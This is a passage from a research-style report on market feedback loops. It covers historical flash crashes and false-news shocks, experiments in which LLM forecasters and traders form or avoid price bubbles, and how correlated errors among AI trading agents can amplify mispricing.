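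The 5% figure understates the program's role. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will account for less than 5% of current volume whenever volume is nearly doubling each minute, which is when the loop is most active. Total volume is also the wrong comparison because much of it came from traders passing the same contracts among themselves, which also made it a bad guide for the program. Of the roughly 80,000 contracts that lasting sellers sold before the pause, the program sold 35,000, or about 44%. If everyone else had behaved the same way without the program, the other sellers' 45,000 contracts would have been fewer than the 50,000 that lasting buyers wanted.

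The critics' better argument is that the program sold even faster during the recovery, yet the recovery continued. A large sale by a crude rule was therefore not enough to cause the crash, which also depended on the market having already lost more than half of its buy orders.

How the program sold is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to take them, which would have put less direct pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, used the seller's trading records and found that half of its orders were market orders, so it was also selling straight to waiting buyers. They suspect that the usual arbitrage between the futures and the stock market broke down, which left the program to sell only to the buyers in Chicago. This is hard to reconcile with the official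 report, in which arbitrageurs passed the fall from one market to the other, though the link may have worked at first and then failed.

In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, but the evidence that the big sale in a thin market contributed to the crash is much stronger than the evidence that Sarao's orders or the data feed did.

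### The Treasury and sterling inquiries

On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US government bond moved within a 37-basis-point range, including a very fast fall and rebound in mid-morning. Five agencies investigated and published their findings in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). They found no single cause, but pointed to a change in investors' mood and positions, fewer waiting orders, and changes in who was buying and selling. They also couldn't explain why trading had stayed so heavy, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

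Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that self-trading rose during the event. In self-trading, the same firm is on both sides of a trade, for example because two of its programs traded with each other. This resembles the volume problem of 2010, because such trades add to volume without providing any information about demand.

Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar just after midnight, London time, on 7 October 2016. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) estimated from the currency's past reactions to orders that the observed selling should have moved the price by between 1.0% and 2.9%. That could account for the 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds, but for less than a third of the whole fall. Two seconds after this initial fall, there were almost no orders to buy sterling, and the trades that followed were at widely spaced prices.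 Sterling recovered most of the loss within ten minutes.

BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) again found several causes. The market was quiet at that hour, traders were selling sterling to hedge options, and stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level) added to the selling as the pound dropped. Some staff on duty also knew less about which trading algorithms suited the conditions. The Independent lists a *Financial Times* report with bad news for sterling among the factors, so a text may have contributed. In *Market Functioning*, a speech on the event, Salmon (2017) said that both human and automated traders had pulled out.

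Stop-loss orders create an even simpler loop than the 9% rule. A fall in price triggers a sale, which pushes the price down further and can trigger the next sale.

### A bankruptcy story six years out of date

On 8 September 2008, a reporter at a financial research firm searched Google for new bankruptcy filings. According to Schaper on the American radio network NPR, the first result was a story on a Florida newspaper's website about the bankruptcy of United Airlines. The story was from 2002, but the reporter took it for current news, and it went out on Bloomberg's financial news service. The research firm said the copy on Google carried that day's date. The newspaper's owner replied that the story was clearly about events in 2002.

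Carvalho, Klagge and Moench studied the aftermath in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (2009). Shares in United's parent company fell by as much as 76% in a few minutes before Nasdaq halted trading. The price rebounded once people knew the story was old, but still closed 11.2% down. Shares in four other big airlines that were not in the story fell by 26 to 32% at their lowest and closed 2.5 to 5.3% down, according to the researchers' post on Liberty Street Economics.

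Carvalho and colleagues used a simple model of what normally moves the share price to estimate where it would have been without the story. After three trading sessions, the price was still further below this estimate than chance would explain. Marron's *How Fast Does the Stock Market Forget False News?* reports that the effect lasted about seven days in total. The effect on the other airlines lasted about as long. Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014), in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, call the mispricing puzzling because the retraction was quick and nothing obvious prevented investors from buying the shares.

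The exact number of days is uncertain because the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed a week after the story appeared, and a model of how airline shares normally behave is least reliable in a week like that. The loss after three sessions is more reliable evidence because it came before Lehman's failure.

A machine was involved at the start, since a search engine ranked an old page first and may have given it a new date. A person then read the page and passed it on. We don't know whether the sellers were programs or people. A 76% fall within minutes suggests that programs took part, but a headline announcing a bankruptcy would make most human traders sell too.

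### A false tweet from a real news agency

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers tweeted from the Associated Press's account that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow dropped 143.5 points, or about 1%, and S&P 500 companies briefly lost more than $136 billion in value (Gambini, 2015, *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*). The market recovered within minutes, once it was clear that the tweet was a hoax.

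The false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House is the standard example of machines trading on false news, but there is little evidence that machines started the fall in stock prices that followed. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blamed a program that searches for combinations of keywords such as "explosion" and "White House", but two weeks later regulators had not identified any firm that ran it. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reports that Eric Hunsader, the head of Nanex, thought people made the first trades and programs that follow the market then joined in. The tweet went out at 1:07:50, and Hunsader estimated that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds later, whereas programs usually respond within milliseconds.

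The timing supports Hunsader's explanation, since 15 seconds is plenty of time for a person to read a tweet and sell. But a program might have waited too, for instance until enough other users had repeated the tweet. Karppi and Crawford concluded in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the event's speed and the algorithms' secrecy make causal claims difficult. Both explanations include a second stage, in which programs that had not processed the tweet sold because the price was falling.

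Rogow describes traders whose programs checked a tweet against dozens of other signals, such as other verified sources, the location of the tweets and broad market moves. When nothing confirmed the story, the programs shut themselves off and stayed out of the market. Market moves are useful as a check for only a few seconds, though. Once the tweet had caused the market to fall, a program that counted the fall as confirmation might have sold too.

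### A headline that was two days early

On 7 April 2025, as share prices plunged after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, posts on the social network X claimed that he was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The posts attributed this to the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett, but in a television interview Hassett had said only that the president would decide. The financial news channel CNBC put the claim on screen shortly after 10 a.m. in New York, and the news agency Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC.

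The S&P 500 had been down more than 4% earlier in the morning. It rose to a gain of more than 3%, then lost that gain when the White House called the report fake. It closed down 0.2%. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, though not for China, and the index rose more than 9%.

CNBC later explained that it had aired the unconfirmed claim while reporting on the market's moves in real time. This part of the episode most resembles the loop at Halden Pumps. The price jumped, journalists looked for the reason, and the reason they found pushed the price up further. Reuters' report then made the claim look better supported than it was. Wang's trading agent counts a story as confirmed once two independent outlets carry it. Two well-known outlets carried this one, but Reuters had copied it from CNBC.

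The public accounts trace how the headline spread between outlets, but none of them traces the orders. Programs that trade on headlines probably made some of the first purchases, but people watching X could have bought within the same few minutes. The later rally suggests that buyers were right to think a pause would be worth a great deal. Their only mistake was believing that one had been announced, which a better sentiment score would not have prevented.

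### A scenario nobody could retract

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small US firm, published an imagined near future in which AI agents upend jobs, markets and mortgages. The firm called it a scenario, not a prediction. Shares in Uber, Mastercard and American Express fell, according to a news report summarised in AInauten's *‘A feedback loop with no brake’*. That title fits the AI-driven economic spiral in Citrini's scenario, but it doesn't describe how the shares fell.

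No evidence shows that programs led the selling, and it is hard to say how much of the fall the scenario caused, because earlier AI worries had already hit the market. In the other three cases, the United story was old, the AP tweet was fake and the tariff headline was false, so somebody could say so and the price had a reason to reverse. Citrini made no factual claim, so no correction could settle whether a reader who sold Mastercard because of the scenario had been foolish or had noticed a real risk for the first time.

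### What carries over to systems that trade on forecasts

An AI system's own forecasts are more like Citrini's scenario than like the AP tweet. The headline "Halden to review dividend policy" was true, but System A misinterpreted it. Halden has no reason to deny a true headline, and it can't correct a forecast it has never seen. The quick recoveries in 2013 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how long such an error would last. United's share price took days to recover even with a prompt and complete correction.

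The 2010 crash raises a separate problem, because a good forecast would not have prevented it. Suppose System A makes a modest forecast for Halden and subtracts its own effect on the price. If A then hands the purchase to a program that buys 9% of the last minute's volume, any burst of trading by System B will still speed up the purchase, and someone auditing only A's beliefs would not find the problem.

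The speed of these events also limits the comparison. Aldrich and colleagues point out that the Flash Crash left almost no trace in closing prices, so an agent that trades every five days, like the ones Wang tested, would have missed it entirely. The same agent would have seen United's 11.2% one-day loss and many stories explaining it. Slow agents are therefore most at risk from smaller errors that still affect the price at the close.

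We also can't estimate from these cases how common such loops are or how often they correct themselves. We know about these cases because prices moved sharply and then reversed, so investigators knew where to look. If a belief pushed a share price 5% too high over three months and the price drifted back down over the next six, there would be no sudden move to investigate.

A modern LLM would probably have handled the United article better than the market did, because the text contained many clues that it was about 2002. But an agent that also read prices would have seen that the shares had just lost three-quarters of their value, as one would expect if the story were true.

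## Do markets of AI traders find the right price or form bubbles?

In a simulated market, researchers set the asset's value and record every forecast, so they can see a slow bubble that might go unnoticed in real share prices. The main human benchmark is the 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues, which is the source of the pricing equation and the asset worth 60 used earlier. Six people played advisers to pension funds and forecast the price over 50 periods. They knew the average dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate that the asset was worth 60. They didn't know the pricing equation or how many other people were forecasting.

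Bubbles formed in five of the six markets. Saxena and colleagues, who reanalysed the results, count a bubble only if the price stays above 300 for at least three periods in a row, which excludes small errors. Across all six markets, the average price was about 204 and the average peak was about 790.

### Fifteen models in the same market

Saxena and colleagues replaced the people with LLMs and kept the instructions nearly the same. In each of the first markets, all six forecasters used the same model. Each of the 15 models was run 6 to 20 times, and every forecaster had to write a justification before giving its forecast.

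Five models formed bubbles. The average peaks in the table include runs without a bubble, while the last two columns cover only runs that had one.

| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
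| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

The limit of 1,000 on forecasts keeps the price from going above about 955. OLMO-Think's average peak was almost exactly 955, which suggests that the limit stopped its bubbles and that the models did not judge the price to be too high. Most of the models also reached the peak in about half the time people took.

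In most of these bubbles, as in four of the five human ones, the price moved away from 60 faster than the 5% per period of a rational bubble. The exception was o3, for which the difference was statistically significant in only one of six runs. But its climbs lasted only about eight periods, which left little data for a statistical test.

Three models stayed at or near the fundamental value of 60. Gemini-3-Flash predicted exactly 60 every time, Gemini-2.5-Flash did almost the same, and GPT-5 Mini's prices peaked about 2% too high on average. The other seven models formed no bubbles, but their prices didn't settle at 60. With GPT-4o Mini, for example, the price averaged 26% too high. For each of the seven, at least 79% of the forecasters made biased predictions.

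Saxena and colleagues think bubbles come from models of middling ability that make aggressive forecasts. A weak model repeats recent prices or extrapolates mildly, so errors shrink over time, and a strong one finds the asset's value of 60. A model in between detects that price rises are getting bigger and forecasts that they will keep growing. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, but not with it switched off in the same market. More reasoning can therefore make a market less stable, at least until the model reasons well enough to find the value.

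### Six different models in one market

The next market had six models. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles on their own, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or near 60, and R1-Llama and Gemma had done neither. Saxena and colleagues ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

A bubble formed in 26 of the 50 runs. In 15 of these, most of the volatility came in the first half, and in 5 it lasted throughout. In the other 6, the market was fairly calm for about 25 periods before the big swings began, so a supervisor watching the first half could not have relied on a calm start to rule out a bubble. Of the 24 runs without a bubble, 15 had prices close to 60 most of the time and 9 were more volatile.

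The two bubble-prone models would have struggled to do this alone. If the other four had kept predicting 60, a price change would have affected only two of the six forecasts, and the feedback strength would have been about 0.32 instead of 0.95. For the swings to grow, the two models would have had to forecast the last price plus more than three times the last price change, compared with 1.05 times when all six extrapolate.

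The other models also predicted prices above 60. If just Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept predicting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, but in some runs it went well beyond that.

### Two good forecasters that joined the bubble

Saxena and colleagues put each of these two models in a market with five Qwen3-14B forecasters to see how its forecasts changed. Both models began by predicting the fundamental value of 60. Once the price had passed 67, that forecast was too far off to earn anything, and both models switched to following the trend.

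GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental value with the trend, then only extrapolated the trend, and its forecasts stayed cautious. Gemini-3-Flash soon began predicting the other forecasters' forecasts and based its own on them. The table shows the average results, with a market of six Qwen forecasters for comparison.

| Sixth forecaster | Its earnings per period | Earnings of each Qwen | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half of it |
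|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash made the price swings sharper and GPT-5 Mini damped them, probably because of how quickly each adjusted its forecasts. Each forecast counts for a sixth of the average that sets the price. If Gemini correctly predicts that the Qwens will raise their forecasts, it raises its own immediately, so the price rises sooner. The same happens in reverse when the price falls. GPT-5 Mini's cautious forecasts lag behind the others, which slows both the rise and the crash.

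Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the Qwen models around it, while GPT-5 Mini earned less. A firm that chose its forecasting model by these earnings would therefore pick Gemini, which made the market more volatile. But this market pays for accurate forecasts, not profitable trades, and Gemini had an unfair advantage. Its justifications sometimes referred to the pricing equation, which it hadn't been given and presumably knew from its training data.

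Both models had good reason to stop forecasting 60. It was still the right value, but with five trend-followers in the market it was a bad forecast of the next price. An AI system can therefore start with a correct estimate of an asset's value and still end up contributing to a bubble, because forecasts based on that estimate keep turning out wrong.

### Markets in which LLMs place orders

Traders in real markets buy and sell as well as forecast. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic design in which 20 traders each start with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods the experimenters buy back every share for 14, which is also its fundamental value throughout (the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the 5% interest rate).

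The typical error (the square root of the average squared distance between the price and 14) was about 21 in the average of 19 human markets. It was about 0.7 when all 20 traders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 when they were GPT-4o. GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, had a typical error of about 5. Its price rose steadily and never crashed, while Grok-2's market had a small bubble and a crash, like the human ones. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's market, the price fell well below 14 before recovering, although anyone who bought then and held the shares could expect to do better than with cash.

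Henning and colleagues conclude that LLM markets are much more rational than human ones and shouldn't be used as substitutes for them in research. They also ran three markets with four traders from each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, while the third had a clear bubble, smaller than the usual human one. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such bubbles would form, but the result is consistent with those from the mixed markets that Saxena and colleagues ran later.

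*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used almost the same design with 14 models and 20 periods, and found many more bubbles. The worst model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a typical error of 10.7, while DeepSeek V3 was almost exactly right. Both papers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so their results for those two models can be compared directly.

| All traders run on | Typical error in Henning and colleagues | Typical error in Ouyang and Sui |
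|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |

The gap between these two nearly identical experiments is a reason to be cautious about both results. The later experiment's instructions even stated that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times, which should have made bubbles less likely. The gap could be due to other differences in wording, the length of the markets, or chance. A claim that a model "prices rationally" should therefore specify the exact set-up as well as the model.

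The two papers do agree that AI traders made smaller pricing errors than humans. Even Llama 3.1's error was only about half the human error that Henning and colleagues measured, though the human bubbles had ten more periods to grow.

### From a past rise to a higher price

Ouyang and Sui also looked at how the bubbles grew. Every period, each trader wrote down its plans, forecast the price up to ten periods ahead, and then placed its orders. When the price had risen 1% in the latest period, traders' forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were about 0.4 percentage points higher. Traders with higher forecasts were more likely to buy, and when buy orders exceeded sell orders, the price tended to rise in the next period.

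Together, these results cover the whole loop from price to belief to order and back to price, which researchers have not managed to observe in real markets. But Ouyang and Sui estimated each step separately, so they did not trace how a particular error grew.

LLMs may act on their beliefs more strongly than people do. Surveys show that human investors act only weakly on their expectations, perhaps because trading takes effort or they aren't paying attention. An LLM writes its forecast and then its order in the same reply, so the forecast directly influences the order. If this holds for real trading agents, replacing human investors with LLMs would strengthen the feedback even if the LLMs' forecasts were no worse.

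The notes suggest that some traders knew the share was overpriced. Ouyang and Sui used DeepSeek to score the notes from 0 to 1 for signs of 20 ways of thinking. The score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it was about 0.2 higher when the price was above 14. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a trader can hardly write about knowingly buying an overpriced share when the share is cheap.

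### How much a prompt can change

Ouyang and Sui then added an instruction to every trader's prompt that encouraged or discouraged one way of thinking. They don't state the unit of their results, which appear to be average prices for a share worth 14.

| Instruction given to every trader | Apparent average price |
|---|---|
| Believe that a new era has begun | 22.53 |
| Chase price trends | 22.28 |
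| Buy overpriced shares to resell them | 22.02 |
| None | 16.96 |
| Stop extrapolating and focus on the value | 14.73 |
| Be more averse to losses | 14.09 |

This is better evidence than the notes, because the researchers changed one thing and saw what happened to the price. An instruction discouraging extrapolation removed about three-quarters of the overpricing. Several other instructions, including those against overconfidence and herding, had no clear effect.

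In the last row, making the traders more averse to losses brought the price closest to 14, presumably because they became reluctant to pay more than that. This is surprising because psychologists usually treat loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains, as a bias. A market can reach the right price because its traders are cautious, so a good average price doesn't prove that they reason well.

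All the traders in these tests received the same instruction. In a real market, one firm's careful prompt would reach only that firm's agents, and other traders might still sway them. The agents that Saxena and colleagues studied abandoned a correct value when those around them followed a trend.

### An order book and an investor forum

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a more realistic exchange with a persistent order book. Eight GPT-4o agents traded a share worth $28. Two were prompted to act as ordinary investors, two as optimists, two as market makers and two as speculators. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. When it started at $56, it stayed far too high for all 15 rounds. Many agents' own estimates also stayed well above $28, even though the share's value follows directly from its dividend and the interest rate.

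Lopez-Lira suggests that LLMs correct prices that are too low better than prices that are too high. The simulation's rules may explain much of this difference. The market had two optimists and no pessimists. Each agent normally started with 10,000 shares and $1 million in cash, enough to buy about 35,700 more shares at the right price of $28, and none could sell shares it didn't own. Buyers could therefore push the price up much more than sellers could push it down. Lopez-Lira later added scenarios with aggressive short selling, which address part of this problem. Markets that start overpriced also don't always stay that way. In the paper's example prompt, a market that opened at $56 traded at $28 one round later.

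The agents also kept to their roles even when this cost them money. An agent acts like an optimist because it was prompted to, so a bubble in this market partly reflects the roles the researcher chose.

The agents in *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) could also talk to one another. The main version had 100 GPT-4o agents, with personalities based on data from 639 users of a Chinese investing site. For five simulated months in 2023, they read real news, traded ten stock indexes and posted on a forum. The forum showed each agent popular posts from others with similar trading habits, so an agent that bought technology shares would mostly see posts from others that had bought them too.

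GPT-4o scored each agent's optimism every day. Average optimism and prices rose together and later fell together. Yang and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which optimism leads to buying, higher prices and more optimism until the price is too high to last. But good news could have raised both optimism and prices without any such loop. A second test is stronger because the researchers changed the news themselves. When they replaced real news with alarming rumours, the ratio of selling to buying doubled. This shows that beliefs move prices in this market, but not how much of the fall came from the agents' reaction to falling prices.

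Yang and colleagues also ran the market with 1,000 agents, and its price index had a correlation of 0.77 with the real one. But the agents were reading the news that had moved the real index, and GPT-4o may have learned about those months in training, so the correlation doesn't show that agents on the forum behave like real investors.

### Why the results differ

Market rules explain some of the disagreement. In the forecasting market, the price depends only on the average forecast. Nobody needs money to push it up, and a forecaster who knows the value can only lower the average slightly and earns nothing for it. In the markets that Henning and colleagues and Ouyang and Sui ran, buyers can run out of cash, and someone who knows the value can sell overpriced shares and earn interest on the cash. The promise to pay 14 for each share on a known date also gives everyone a reason to think about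 the value. These differences may explain why several models did worse than people in the forecasting market while all did better than people in the trading markets. But people formed large bubbles under both sets of rules, so the promise of a final payment doesn't prevent them.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In Ouyang and Sui's results, Llama 3.3 70B had a typical error of 0.2, compared with 10.7 for its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini also improved from one version to the next, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Ouyang and Sui cite work by Cartea and colleagues in which greater reasoning effort reduced speculation but didn't end it, and with Qwen3-14B, reasoning started the bubbles.

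Mixing models can improve or worsen pricing, depending on the pair. When Ouyang and Sui split a market evenly between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini traders, the pricing error was well below that of GPT-4o Mini alone. In some other pairs, the error was about as large as with the worse model alone. Average results for single models are therefore a poor guide to the markets real investors would face, where many models trade.

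*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that LLMs in versions of classic herding experiments relied more on their own information than people do and followed the crowd less. It suggests that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer bubbles, although the LLMs did herd when guided to. But resistance to herding doesn't protect a market from bubbles that form because every forecaster extrapolates the same price. Such bubbles formed in Saxena and colleagues' markets, even though the forecasters never saw each other's forecasts.

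Small choices in the setup can also determine the outcome before any trading begins. In a simulated market that Vidler helped build, giving the LLM even a slight reluctance to trade stopped all trading.

### Experiments that the models may have read about

Descriptions of the 2008 experiment have been public for years. When Saxena and colleagues asked each model to identify it from the instructions alone, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified it and gave its main result. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave only the result, and no model could give the height of the bubbles.

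Saxena and colleagues conclude that this knowledge doesn't explain their main findings. That is convincing for most of the bubbles, since four of the five models that formed them showed no sign of knowing the experiment. It is less convincing for the calm markets, because all three models whose prices stayed at or near 60 knew something about it. They may have calculated the value from the dividend and the interest rate, which is easy for a strong model, or they may have recognised a famous test and given the textbook answer. An experiment with unfamiliar rules could separate the two explanations. But recognising the experiment isn't enough to prevent a bubble, since o3 knew it and formed a bubble every time.

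None of these traders had real money at stake. In the forecasting market, a model that was wrong for 20 periods still had a sixth of the influence on the price. A real fund that did so badly would lose clients or capital, and its staff might switch the system off. That would remove some bad forecasters, but it would also remove a fund that was right about a bubble but bet against it too early. Except for TwinMarket, the markets were also small, with 6 to 24 traders, so one unusual agent could affect the price much more than it would on a large exchange.

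AI companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones. Newer models will probably find the value more often when it follows from a simple formula, as it did in all these markets except TwinMarket. A company like Halden Pumps has no such formula, so even a very capable model has to rely partly on the price and on what others seem to believe. Gemini-3-Flash's behaviour among the five Qwens, where it could no longer predict the price from the value, is therefore a better guide to how it would trade Halden's shares than its perfect record of predicting 60 on its own.

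## What happens when many AI traders make the same mistake?

Suppose many funds, not only System A's owner, run AI agents that read the headline "Halden to review dividend policy" and estimate what the shares are worth. Each estimate is typically wrong by 2. If the errors are unrelated, some agents value Halden too high and others too low, so most of their orders cancel out. But if all the agents take the headline as good news, their orders add up.

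How much cancels depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Let v be the variance of one trader's error, which is its average square if errors average zero. Let c be the average correlation between two traders' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With N traders, the sum of the errors has a variance of v for each trader, plus cv for each of the N(N − 1) ways to pair one trader with another:

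variance of the sum = Nv + N(N − 1)cv

Averaging divides the sum by N and therefore its variance by N²:

variance of the average = (1 − c)v/N + cv

As more traders join, (1 − c)v/N shrinks, but cv stays the same because it doesn't contain N. A typical error of 2 means that v is 4. The table shows the typical error of the average estimate, which is the square root of its variance.

| Number of traders | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
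|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.41 |

Increasing the number of traders from 10 to 1,000 removes nine-tenths of the error in their average estimate if their errors are unrelated, but less than 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, a thousand traders together are about as accurate as two independent ones. The effective number of independent traders is N/(1 + (N − 1)c), where N is the number of traders and c is the correlation between their errors, and it can never exceed 1/c.

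Feedback then enlarges the remaining error. If each agent forecasts the latest price plus its own lasting error, and the feedback strength is 0.9, the price ends up wrong by nine times the average error. An average error of 0.06 would leave Halden mispriced by about 0.6, and an average error of 1.41 would leave it mispriced by about 13.

Agents can trade alike because they run on the same model and interpret information in similar ways. They can also run on different models but read the same inputs, such as an inaccurate news story. Or they can follow the same risk rules, such as selling half of a holding after a 15% loss, and then they sell together even if their beliefs about Halden differ.

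### How similar are the errors of different models?

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured c, the correlation between two agents' errors, on quiz questions with one right and one wrong answer. Across four small models, c was 0.68 for agents running on the same model and 0.40 for agents running on different models. The researchers also had agents running on one Llama model bet against each other on the answers. The effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, whether the market had 5 agents or 40.

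Some of this similarity comes from preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. It raised the correlation among agents running on the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion.

These correlations give a rough idea of how much using several models could help. About 40% of the variance is shared by all the models, another 28% is shared only by agents on the same model, and 32% belongs to the individual agent. Spreading a very large crowd evenly over ten models would lower c from 0.68 to about 0.43. This would raise the effective number of forecasters from 1.5 to 2.3, and adding more models could not raise it above 2.5.

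The figures may be higher than they would be for trading. The quiz is about popular misconceptions, which models trained on similar text are likely to share. Some questions are also harder than others, which would make people's errors correlated too.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and their co-authors had seven LLMs make trading decisions in 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. For each model, they fitted a line that predicted its trades from the gap. They treated the trading that the line didn't predict as the part that doesn't move the price towards value, and compared this remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

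Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests had more similar remainders. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a c of about 0.48. That is close to the right-hand column of the table above.

But the remainder also includes similarity that isn't error, such as two models both responding sensibly to an analyst's view. A capable model may also answer more consistently, which raises the correlation even if the models share no more mistakes. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 separate comparisons would.

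### The same commentary for every trader

Ross and colleagues then put LLM traders in a simulated market with a single asset. Its value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The other participants were a market maker and noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The LLMs received the price, its recent history and an imprecise signal of the value.

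As LLMs replaced noise traders, the tracking error, which is the average distance between price and value, fell steadily for all three models tested. With only LLMs trading, the remaining error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scores highest on general tests, but it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between price and value, so it corrected the price least. All the traders in each market ran on the same model, but their similarity did no harm on average because the belief they shared was roughly true.

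In the next experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. Mixed, generic commentary did little harm. When all eight pieces instead claimed that the value signal was 25 to 30% too high, the tracking error in markets with only LLM traders rose to five to seven times that of a market of noise traders. Every order had moved the price towards value with the generic commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so with the false commentary.

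We can infer little about real news from the size of this effect, because the commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate. An agent that saw a signal of 100 and followed the commentary exactly would value the asset at between 77 and 80. Much of the error could therefore come from agents obeying text in the prompt rather than misreading ambiguous evidence. The design also built in the correlation, since every LLM agent used the same commentary, while the noise traders were unaffected because they read nothing. It would have been fairer to compare the LLMs with people who had read the same commentary.

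This experiment had only three runs of each version, and the earlier market had five of each. Still, whatever the exact figures, the two experiments together support the conclusion that the same agents can improve or damage a market, depending on whether the text they all read is accurate. Testing each agent on accurate information would therefore not reveal the danger.

### Several models installed, one model trading

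Even when a market includes several models, most orders can come from one of them. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with 15 agents, five each using small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The agents could buy, sell or do nothing, and the researchers changed only the wording of a company announcement.

Mistral agents took 14% of their opportunities to trade when an announcement of layoffs gave only the facts, and 75% when it also explained and interpreted the layoffs. Mistral's share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although it still ran a third of the agents. Over all the runs, orders went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

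Rewording an announcement of new share sales raised Qwen's share of the orders by 48 percentage points, but the balance of orders changed by only three because the models' reactions offset one another. In six further events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment without changing the facts again changed which models traded. In three of the six, the exact wording affected which models gained a larger share of the orders.

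The number of models that funds have installed can therefore overstate how many independent opinions reach the market on a given day. These were small models, and larger ones might react less to wording. In a real market, companies and journalists would choose the wording of announcements, and they have no reason to know which models will respond to it.

### Selling together without sharing a belief

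Risk rules can synchronize trades even when traders' beliefs differ. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a future in which chatbots manage many clients' savings. The clients hold cash and 20 US shares, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. A client's agent updates its opinions when the client opens a chat, but it checks the account's risk every day.

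Half of the accounts have a volatility target. If a client's target is 12% and the portfolio's measured volatility rises to 18%, the agent sells a third of the shares. All the agents measure volatility with the same formula, so many of them sell on the same day. Their sales push prices down, which raises measured volatility and triggers more sales. On 30% of accounts, another rule halves the client's holdings after a 15% loss. Clients are also more likely to open a chat after a big market move. This loop can run even if no agent has a wrong belief about any company. Stop-loss orders added to sterling's fall in 2016 in a similar way.

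Kohli measured how far the agents' trading moved the whole market over five days. In the worst 1% of cases, it pushed the market down by at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of all shares, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These drops were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The ratios are uncertain because they come from three runs per setting.

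The agents did the most damage in fast crashes. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the low point, so the market ended up no lower than it would have without them.

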